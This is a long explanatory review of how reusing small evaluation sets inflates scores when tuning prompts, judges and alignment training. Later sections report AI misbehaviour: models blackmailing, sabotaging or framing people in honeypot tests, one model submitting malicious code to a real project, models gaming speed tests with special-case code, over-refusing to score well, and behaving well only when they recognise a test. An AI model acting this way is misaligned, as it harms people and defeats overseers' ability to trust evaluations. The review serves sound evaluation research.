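Hu and Tang ran similar tests on two published prompt optimisers. GEPA has a language model study failures and rewrite the prompt, and it returns the version with the best score on a validation set. MIPROv2 generates a fixed pool of instructions and searches for the best by testing them on a validation set. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, did the tasks, and a larger one wrote the prompts. The table compares the gain that each optimiser's validation scores implied with the gain on the 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs:

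| Optimiser and task | 16 items: reported gain | Real gain | 256 items: reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures show that a developer shouldn't quote the validation score that the optimiser uses to choose a prompt. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the figures don't discredit them.

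GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 validation items as with 256. Testing a prompt on the smaller set used less of the budget, so GEPA could try about ten times as many rewrites of the prompt. MIPROv2 tested nearly the same pool of instructions with either set, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC. A small set can therefore be good enough for finding a better prompt even if it is useless for measuring the improvement.

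Alignment teams seldom start from a one-sentence prompt, so Hu and Tang's tests with better starting instructions are more relevant to them. In these tests, Qwen3.5-4B started with a competent instruction from one of its own earlier runs. With 16 items, the loops' average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. Luck can therefore account for the entire reported gain when little room for improvement remains. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing results from the first half, so the evidence is less firm than in the main experiment.

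### Stricter rules and 64 fresh items

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a new prompt. Hu and Tang compared the "greedy" rule, which accepts any improvement, with three stricter ones. The first required a significant result on McNemar's test. The second required the winner on half the items to also beat the current prompt on the other half. The third used results from earlier runs to estimate whether a new prompt was likely to be a real improvement.

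None of these alternatives beat the greedy rule over whole runs. With 16 items, choosing on one half and confirming on the other ended 1.6 points behind on average, and the rule based on earlier runs ended 2.1 points behind, though both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, where it missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement. It accepted only 3 new versions in 16 runs, compared with 41 under the greedy rule. On Banking77, where most changes did harm, it lost nothing by accepting no new versions.

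The stricter rules did help in a separate test of single decisions, each made on a fresh selection set. With 16 items, greedy decisions lowered accuracy by about half a point on average. The rule based on earlier runs avoided this, mainly by accepting fewer changes. So a strict rule is most useful when a team starts with a good prompt and most edits are likely to make it worse.

Whichever rule a team uses to choose a prompt, it can measure the gain properly on items that played no part in the choice. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 such items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop itself used with a 16-item set. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' estimates of their gains were 10.8 points too high on average. Scoring on the fresh items removed this bias and cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

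An error of nearly 6 points is still large when the average real gain in these runs was 6.2 points. Using 128 fresh items reduced the error to 4.4 points, but measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the score of the prompt that happened to win from the performance a team should expect on new data if it repeated the whole tuning process. The expected performance is more useful for deciding whether tuning is worth the effort. In their experiments with 11 open-weight models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, relying on the winning prompt's score could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one.

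### What carries over to alignment labels

Hu and Tang's tasks all have fixed correct answers that a program can check. Selection bias doesn't depend on the subject of the items, so it will also affect scores on sets labelled for sycophancy or refusals, and it will still grow with the number of prompts tried and shrink with the size of the set. The amount of inflation will differ, though. If an assistant's true pass rate is 90%, its score can't be 13 to 20 points too high, because it can't exceed 100%. A team that writes five prompts by hand also has fewer chances of a lucky high score than a loop that tries up to 80.

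However, alignment scores also contain noise from variation in replies and from annotators' mistakes, which is largely absent from these tasks. Where this noise differs between prompts, it increases the inflation.

Alignment teams also often use a judge to score replies, and testing on fresh items won't reveal whether tuning has exploited the judge's biases. If the judge gives long replies higher scores, tuning may find a prompt that produces long replies, and they will score higher on new items too. A team can check for this by having a second judge or a person score the results.

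In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for four models that wrote answers to Swiss law exam questions, using scores and feedback from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). An optimiser used 60 questions to generate feedback and another 240 to choose between prompts. The researchers then tested the chosen prompts on 2,541 new questions.

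Every prompt tuned with a single judge beat the original on the new questions, by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100 according to the judge used for tuning. When the other judge scored the prompts, those tuned with the strict judge gained only 1.0 to 5.8 points, while those tuned with the lenient judge gained 3.5 to 12.1. For three of the four models, the strict judge gave higher scores to the prompts tuned with the lenient judge than to those tuned with its own feedback.

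The researchers conclude that strict feedback led to overfitting. They found that it produced narrow instructions tied to particular cases, such as which articles of the criminal code to avoid in a question about defamation. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the other judge's scores and from reading the prompts. All the gains held up on new questions, so the study shows only that the strict judge's prompts generalised less well. Each combination of model and judge also had just one tuning run, and another might have produced a different prompt.

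### Judges tuned on their own test

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, provide a more direct example of a judge's prompt fitting the model and items used to tune it. They needed a judge to rate how faithfully a text reported a set of facts. They labelled 540 texts by hand without seeing the judge's scores, then repeatedly revised the judge's prompt while testing it with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. They also labelled 108 texts that they did not use for tuning. All the judges in this table used the final prompt:

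| Judge | Weighted kappa on the 540 tuning texts | On the 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview (used for tuning) | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |

Agreement with the human scores fell sharply only for DeepSeek, the model that the researchers had used for tuning. The other judges did about as well on the held-out texts as on the tuning texts, so the held-out texts weren't simply harder. Chance may still explain part of DeepSeek's drop, because its rate of exact matches fell by 6.7 points, not much more than the standard error of about 5 points.

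The held-out labels affected the study's main result. The researchers tested whether models report facts less faithfully when those facts contradict what the models already know. The effect was 0.18 points on a five-point scale using DeepSeek's scores, but only 0.05 using those of Kimi K3, the judge they chose instead.

Tuning a judge's prompt can also fail to help. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) used language models to revise a judge's prompt for rating news summaries on four criteria. They tuned it on 160 summaries and tested it on another 480. In 6 of 10 set-ups, none of the 12 revisions agreed with human ratings better than the starting instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5". In one set-up that accepted every revision without checking it on separate items, the average rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.184 in seven steps, even though the revisions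 had improved results on the batches used for tuning. The largest gain in any set-up was 0.031, which is probably slightly inflated because it is the best of 12 steps on the same 480 summaries.

A held-out set has to be large enough to measure the improvement. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) built a judge for an AI assistant used at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five experts rated the assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities, including completeness and relevance. The researchers drew worked examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of the questions and kept the other 10 to test the judge. Adding the examples raised the judge's alignment with the experts' majority verdict from 0.80 to 0.86.

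Separating the 10 test questions from the examples was the right approach, but the gain is tiny in absolute terms. The test has 40 ratings, four for each question. A rating earns 1 point if it matches the experts' verdict, half a point if it is one step away and nothing if it is two steps away. The rise from 0.80 to 0.86 is therefore 2.5 points out of 40, or a net five single-step corrections. Even if exactly five ratings had improved and none had got worse, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and that figure assumes the ratings are independent, which ratings of the same answer aren't. Granqvist and colleagues had also picked their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from four models because it agreed best with the experts on all 30 questions, including the 10 they later used for the test. Both 0.80 and 0.86 are therefore probably slightly too high.

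## Does repeated reuse of one set always cause serious overfitting?

Repeated reuse doesn't always cause serious overfitting. Researchers tuned image classifiers against the same two benchmarks for almost a decade with little sign of it. But those benchmarks contain at least 10,000 test images each. A developer who reads the failures in a set of 100 conversations and rewrites the prompt in response has much less protection against overfitting.

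### Candidates chosen in advance

Suppose the team writes k prompts before it sees any scores, then tests them all on the same n randomly drawn items. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one prompt's score misses its true value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the k scores misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε shows that, with 95% probability, every score is within

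√(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n))

of the truth. For 100 prompts, this margin is about 20 percentage points with 100 items and 2 points with 10,000. The number of prompts matters much less than the number of items. With 100 items, going from 100 prompts to a million widens the margin only from 20 points to 30.

The formula's margin covers any true score and the unluckiest of the prompts, so it is much larger than the average inflation of 6.7 points calculated earlier for the best of 100 equally good prompts on 100 items.

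### When each candidate depends on earlier scores

The guarantee covers a list of prompts the team wrote before scoring. If the team instead writes each prompt in response to earlier scores, a different sample of conversations would have led to different prompts, so a guarantee has to cover every prompt the team might have written.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, count these possibilities by how much information the feedback reveals. Feedback of b bits can lead to at most 2ᵇ different outcomes. A score on 100 items has 101 possible values, or nearly 7 bits. For 20 prompts fixed in advance, the margin is 18 points. If each prompt can depend on all earlier scores, the margin is 68 points, which is too wide to be useful. If the team learns only whether each prompt beat the best so far, the margin is about 30 points.

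Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that this is more than a technicality. Imagine a contest to predict the hidden labels of 100 conversations. A contestant who never reads the conversations does the following:

1. Submit many lists of labels, each produced by tossing a coin for every conversation.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each conversation, submit the label that most of the kept lists give.

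The kept lists match the hidden labels about 54% of the time. Because their errors are independent, a majority vote turns this small advantage into a large one:

| Random lists | Best single list | Majority vote | Upper limit if fixed in advance | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 72% | 70% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 97% | 73% | 50% |

The contestant would still do no better than chance on new conversations. Blum and Hardt ran this attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The final list scored far above chance on those labels but at about chance on another 8,000. They prove that the error can grow with √(k/n), whereas it grows only with √(log k/n) for candidates fixed in advance.

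The contestant adapted only once, when combining the lists. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, 2014) also point out that a single round of adaptation is enough to break the usual guarantee. The attack proves that reuse can be disastrous, but it doesn't show that reuse usually is, because nobody improves an assistant by submitting random labels.

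### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested models from the previous decade on the new images.

Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but their ranking stayed almost the same. Overfitting to the old test images should have made the later models' gains smaller on the new sets. Instead, each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on the old ImageNet set to about 1.1.

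Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how readily human labellers had matched the images to their categories. Average accuracy was 12 points lower on one version than on the original set, and 2 points higher on another. Likewise, if the sycophancy team gets a lower score on a fresh set of 100 conversations, the prompt may have overfitted, or the new annotators may be stricter. The ImageNet experiment also can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

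In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by studying 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle in 2014 as clear evidence of overfitting, but Roelofs and colleagues found little. In the most popular contests scored by accuracy, one of which drew 35,000 submissions, even the top tenth of submissions showed gaps of only about 1 point between public and private scores.

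*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents overfitting as a greater danger and illustrates it with plots of public and private scores. It includes some of the contests because they had the largest gaps between the two scores, so the plots show that large gaps occur but not how often.

The exceptions in the 2019 study matter more for golden sets. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. One had a split that wasn't properly random. The others had very little test data: a public set of 90 items, private sets of 100 and 209, and about 4,000 recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as overfitting, because scores on small sets are noisy and the gaps shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, so their reassuring result is little evidence that a set of 100 can be reused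 safely.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned hyperparameters on test data, which is normally against the rules. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as how fast a model learns. In each run, they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, then compared the test score of the model that did best on the test set with that of the model that did best on a separate validation set. They did 30 runs for each of 40 combinations of model and dataset, training 36,000 models in all.

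Choosing models on the test set inflated scores on every dataset, but usually by less than the scores varied from run to run. On CIFAR-10, the two methods picked equally good models in 48% of runs, and almost always the same model. On MRPC, a much smaller paraphrase-recognition dataset, they picked equally good models in only 13% of runs, and for half the models the inflation slightly exceeded the run-to-run variation. The ranking of the models barely changed on any dataset.

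All 30 settings were random, so none depended on an earlier score. The experiment measured the luck in picking a winner, without the extra risk from adapting to feedback. The rankings also survived because every model got the same treatment. Fregonara and colleagues warn that comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data favours the former. A comparison is similarly unfair when an alignment team tests a prompt it has revised 20 times on the golden set against an old prompt it never tuned there.

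### Do the same protections apply to 100 conversations?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why the large benchmarks held up under repeated reuse. The simplest is their size, since the margin for 100 fixed candidates is ten times narrower with 10,000 items than with 100 items.

A few small benchmarks have also been used heavily. From 2020 to 2024, four contests based on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles used the same 100 hidden tasks and gave contestants about 10,000 scores. In *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers call this a significant risk of overfitting, but they didn't measure how much occurred. Comparing scores on the hidden and public tasks wouldn't have shown how much because, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the public tasks were easier. The next version of the benchmark has 120 tasks for interim scores and another 120 for final scores.

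Similarity between candidates also reduces overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For models of typical accuracy, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes. By the earlier formula for selection bias, that correlation cuts the inflation by more than a third.

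The sycophancy team can reduce overfitting by making only small edits to its prompt. If 20 equally good prompts each pass 90% of conversations and any two differ on 6% of verdicts, the best prompt's score is expected to be inflated by about 3.2 points, compared with 5.6 for unrelated prompts.

The remaining explanation is that researchers learn little from each test. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are unwittingly following their Ladder algorithm, which limits what a leaderboard reveals. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop machine-learning models and told the agents only whether each attempt improved on the best so far. These agents did at least as well as others that saw full scores.

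A developer who reads failures learns far more than this, because they see what the user wrote, how the assistant replied and why the annotator objected. Whether they then overfit depends on how general their edits are. Suppose the assistant fails in 10% of conversations, and all ten failures in the set involve praise for a flawed plan. An instruction to point out serious flaws before praising anything could fix those ten and most similar failures in users' conversations.

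Now suppose the assistant has a thousand equally rare ways to fail, and the ten failures are of ten different kinds. The developer adds a rule for each, such as "check café budgets for rent". The score on the set rises from 90% to 100%, but the rules prevent only 1% of failures among users, so the true pass rate rises from 90% to 90.1%. This took only one round of edits, so the number of times a team has reused its set can badly understate the risk of overfitting.

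### Feedback on several criteria

A team that doesn't read the items still often sees more than one score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied benchmarks that score models on several criteria and let users decide how much each one counts. Letting users choose the weights weakens the protection from responding only to clear improvements, because a model can be the best so far under many different weightings. If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for candidates chosen in advance. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the number of items needed can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

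The researchers then attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority-vote trick. Each submission answered every question with one of two language models, chosen at random for each question, and the final submission combined the promising ones by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's scores on individual tasks unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task.

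| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and held-out scores (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attacker ranks first on reused items but not on held-out ones | 49% of trials | 95% of trials |

The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than an alignment team would make by hand. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes this kind of overfitting. Their result still makes the Kaggle evidence less reassuring for a team that scores replies with a checklist, because Kaggle contestants saw a single score.

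### Programs written for the test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) documents unintended overfitting. Three language models tried to speed up programs for graphics processors. After each attempt, the model received its program's speed and accuracy on several test configurations, such as different input sizes. The search kept a new program only if it improved the overall score. At the end, Gallego tested the best program on a configuration that the search had not used.

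Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the exposed configurations, 16 (30%) did not keep that gain on the new one. Nine of the 16 had been optimised specifically for the exposed configurations. One of these, by Claude Opus 4.7, was 8.1 times as fast as the original on the exposed configurations but 10% slower on the new one. It had a special fast route for a parameter value that all the exposed configurations shared. Of the other seven programs, two gave wrong answers, three relied on strategies that suited only the exposed tests, and two could not improve on the new configuration because the hardware was already at its limit.

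The task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the new configuration, and four more programs passed the final test with code written specifically for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the search, the programs no longer contained such code. The overall pass rate stayed about the same, but on one task GPT-5.5's program went from running 2.3 times as fast as the original on the new configuration to running about a third slower than the original. Similarly, conversations that a developer has already read can't provide a fair final test, even if the developer never scored a prompt on them.

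The new configurations differed from the exposed ones by design, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often a gain would disappear on fresh items from the same source. Code can also check for an exact number, which makes it easy to treat one test case differently, while a general instruction in a system prompt affects many conversations at once.

### Can a short prompt memorise the set?

The best argument that prompt tuning is fairly safe rests on that difference. A prompt of a few sentences can hold few details of individual test items, so if the prompt works well on those items, it probably does so for reasons that also apply to other items.

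Bertran and colleagues tested this idea on machine-learning strategies. One agent developed a model using validation scores, a second summarised the first agent's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a third tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. Across eight datasets, 32 tokens were largely enough to reproduce the result. In a separate experiment, they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. These false gains disappeared when another agent worked from a short summary of the strategy.

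The agents in the main experiment never saw the validation examples, whereas a developer who reads failures does. The validation sets were also much larger than a golden set, with at least 5,000 examples each. For any prompt of up to B tokens from a vocabulary of V possible tokens, Bertran and colleagues give this 95% margin:

√([(B + 1)ln V + ln(2/0.05)]/(2n))

With 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the margin is 20 points for 5,000 items. For 100 items it is 138 points, which is too wide to constrain a score between 0 and 100. In principle, three tokens can specify which 10 of 100 conversations the annotators marked as sycophantic.

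No judge could make sense of such a code, so it seems too pessimistic to treat every string of tokens as equally likely. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a language model to estimate how natural a prompt is, and give tighter guarantees to more natural prompts. If the model assigns the prompt a probability P and its observed error rate is ê, they calculate

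A = [ln(1/P) + ln(2√n/0.1)]/n

and, with 90% confidence,

true error ≤ ê + √(2êA) + 2A.

In one study, researchers tuned prompts for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using about 150 to 300 labelled comments. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best guarantee, an error rate of at most 47%. Its actual error rate on test data was 11%. A longer prompt tuned purely for accuracy had a lower error rate on the tuning data (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher one on the test data (14.1% against 11.2%). This fits the idea that simple prompts overfit less, although the confidence intervals for the test errors overlapped.

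If a prompt as natural as "Is this hate speech?" had an observed error of 10% on 100 items, the theory would guarantee only that its true error is at most about 77%. The true error may well be much lower, but the theory can't confirm that with so few items.

Small sets can support useful guarantees when the team chooses from a short, fixed list. In *The Price of Choosing Examples*, Li and Long (2026) tested 64 recipes for selecting worked examples for a prompt that sorted bank customers' messages. They picked recipes at random but favoured those with good scores. In over 99% of repeated samples, 64 validation messages for one model and 128 for another were enough to guarantee a lower error than that of a prompt without examples.

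Li and Long also show that the effect of adapting adds up over rounds of editing. If the final prompt and the choices behind it carry I nats of information about the items (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the average inflation is at most √(I/(2n)). To guarantee less than 5 points of inflation with 100 items, the team could use only about 0.7 bits, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question can carry. With 10,000 items, it could use about 72 bits. A developer who reads failures and edits freely leaves no record from which to calculate I, but the team doesn't need to know I if it scores the finished prompt on fresh conversations.

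## Does a higher score on the set mean better behaviour elsewhere?

A prompt can keep its high score on fresh conversations and still fail in situations those conversations rarely include. Suppose half of the assistant's logged conversations are about writing, 2% are about health, and the rest contain no sycophancy. The assistant flatters users in 18% of the writing conversations, and in half of the health conversations it agrees with a false medical belief, such as that garlic can replace antibiotics. Overall, 10% of conversations are sycophantic (0.5 × 18% + 0.02 × 50%).

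Most failures in the golden set will be overpraised essays, so the team tells the assistant to name the weakest part of any text before praising it. Flattery about writing falls from 18% to 2%, but the assistant's handling of health conversations doesn't change. Measured alignment rises from 90% to 98%, and a fresh sample from the same logs will show the same gain, because the gain is real. But a fresh sample of 100 will contain only about two health conversations, and has a 13% chance of containing none. If a clinic adopts the assistant, about half of its patients' conversations will end in false reassurance.

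The golden set can't distinguish between these three prompts:

| What the prompt does | Golden set | Fresh conversations from the same logs | Health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a separate rule for each failure in the set | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| Stops flattery about writing | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Stops flattery on most subjects | 98% | 98% | 90% |

The first prompt fits chance features of particular items. Testing it on fresh items reveals this, just as it reveals when luck has inflated the top-scoring prompt's result. The second prompt has changed the assistant's behaviour in one type of situation, and it looks as good as the third when tested on fresh items from the same source.

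The same ambiguity arises when developers train a model instead of prompting it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on artificial documents about a "Model Spec", a developer's description of how its models should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents discussed. The examples of good behaviour in that training therefore did not determine what the models would do in other situations.

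### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of chats without tool use. That training had worked for chatbots, but it did not carry over to tasks in which the model acted on its own.

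The researchers measured misbehaviour with three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. In the main comparison, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different kinds of data:

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model resists temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
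| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data looked much less like the test. In the advice chats, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, whereas in a honeypot the model has to act. Yet the model trained on advice also had the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve results on such audits.

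Two released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to almost zero. But in situations very different from the honeypots, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky because it can remove the warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem.

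Another experiment used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) and stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

These results don't prove that training generalises better simply because it differs from the test. The answers in the advice data were also more carefully written, and a model had revised them to fit the constitution. Without that revision, misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19% instead of about 1%. The experiments trained the models, while the sycophancy team is only editing a system prompt. A prompt that explains why flattery harms users may carry over to medical beliefs better than a rule about essays, but the team would have to test that.

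### One benchmark or several

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied this question on a much larger scale in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, as part of work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce each of ten alignment failures, including sycophancy and deception, in a small open-weight model. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents saw each method's scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions.

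For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method scored zero overall if it left any benchmark unimproved, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on just one.

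For each failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. For sycophancy, the agents optimised for benchmarks of factual answers, feedback and personal disputes. In the held-out benchmark, users defended a false premise over several turns.

The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer provide an unbiased final score. For the final score, they used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the tested model, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

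When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the team had optimised, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark. On a third, the figure was −11.9%, meaning the trained model did worse than the original.

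Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Each team optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on the first team's benchmark, 24% on the second's and 79% on the third's. The winning methods changed scores on the other refusal tests by an average of no more than 3 percentage points in either direction.

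The agents never saw the test questions, so they couldn't have written a rule for each one. They had probably found methods that suited how one benchmark presented the problem. A model can also score well on a benchmark of harmful requests by refusing everything. On HarmBench, methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed the researchers' check for over-refusal closed 29%.

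The single-benchmark experiments covered only two of the ten failures, so they can't show how many benchmarks are enough. The held-out benchmarks also varied in how similar they were to the optimised ones. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark was a set of new games from a collection that the agents had already optimised against. For prompt injection, the optimised benchmarks used text tasks, while the held-out one used an agent with tools, which is a harder test of generalisation.

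A better score on the optimised benchmarks did predict better behaviour in the Petri audits, but only up to a point. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking for two failures (lower ratings are better):

| | Untrained model | Bottom of the ranking | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

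Methods in the middle of the ranking did much better than those at the bottom, but the top methods did little or no better than the middle ones. Luck may explain part of this, since the study warns, when comparing the agents' methods with ideas from human researchers, that the best of roughly 150 scored methods is "biased upwards". With only four audited methods per failure, the researchers can't tell whether the benefit levels off.

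The safety benchmarks also missed a side effect. After training with the chosen methods, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the researchers' check, which allowed for sampling error on 200 prompts. But chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten, so the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

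### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well on a set because it recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) followed this up with 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. The rate was 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

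However, the newer Claude models mentioned that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't be confident that better alignment explains the fall in attacks.

A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test items and always behaves well on those, but fails on a share f of the rest. Then

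observed failure rate = (1 − a) × f

Suppose the observed failure rate falls from 10% to 3%. The model may have improved, so that its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test (f) is now 3%, and the share of test items it recognises (a) is still zero. Or f may still be 10%, while a has risen from zero to 70% and the model behaves well on every item it recognises. In the second case, users would see no improvement unless the model also mistook their conversations for tests.

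A team can't easily measure *a*. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the scenarios, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, but it raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. The question may have suggested the answer, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings about the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of such recognition in about 29% of transcripts from one set of behavioural tests.

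Recognising that a scenario is artificial can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attempted delivery in 32%. It might have been more careful with real targets. But the researchers advise treating such behaviour as important evidence, because models can be wrong about what is simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated. Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

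Scores on a recognisable set become harder to interpret when the set is used repeatedly. Invented test items often share features, such as stock company names or a dilemma with one obvious temptation. If a developer trains on similar items and keeps whichever version of the model scores best, a model that behaves well only when those features appear is as likely to be kept as one that behaves well in general. After several rounds, the developer can't tell from the score alone which kind of model they have selected. Publishing the items adds another risk, because later models may be trained on them. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario.

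The risk is probably smaller for a team that only edits a system prompt and tests it on real conversations, because these contain fewer signs of a test and editing the prompt doesn't make the model memorise the items. But the team can still end up choosing a prompt that works only on messages like those in the set, such as ones where users state a false belief in a single clear sentence.

### Second tests that can answer the question

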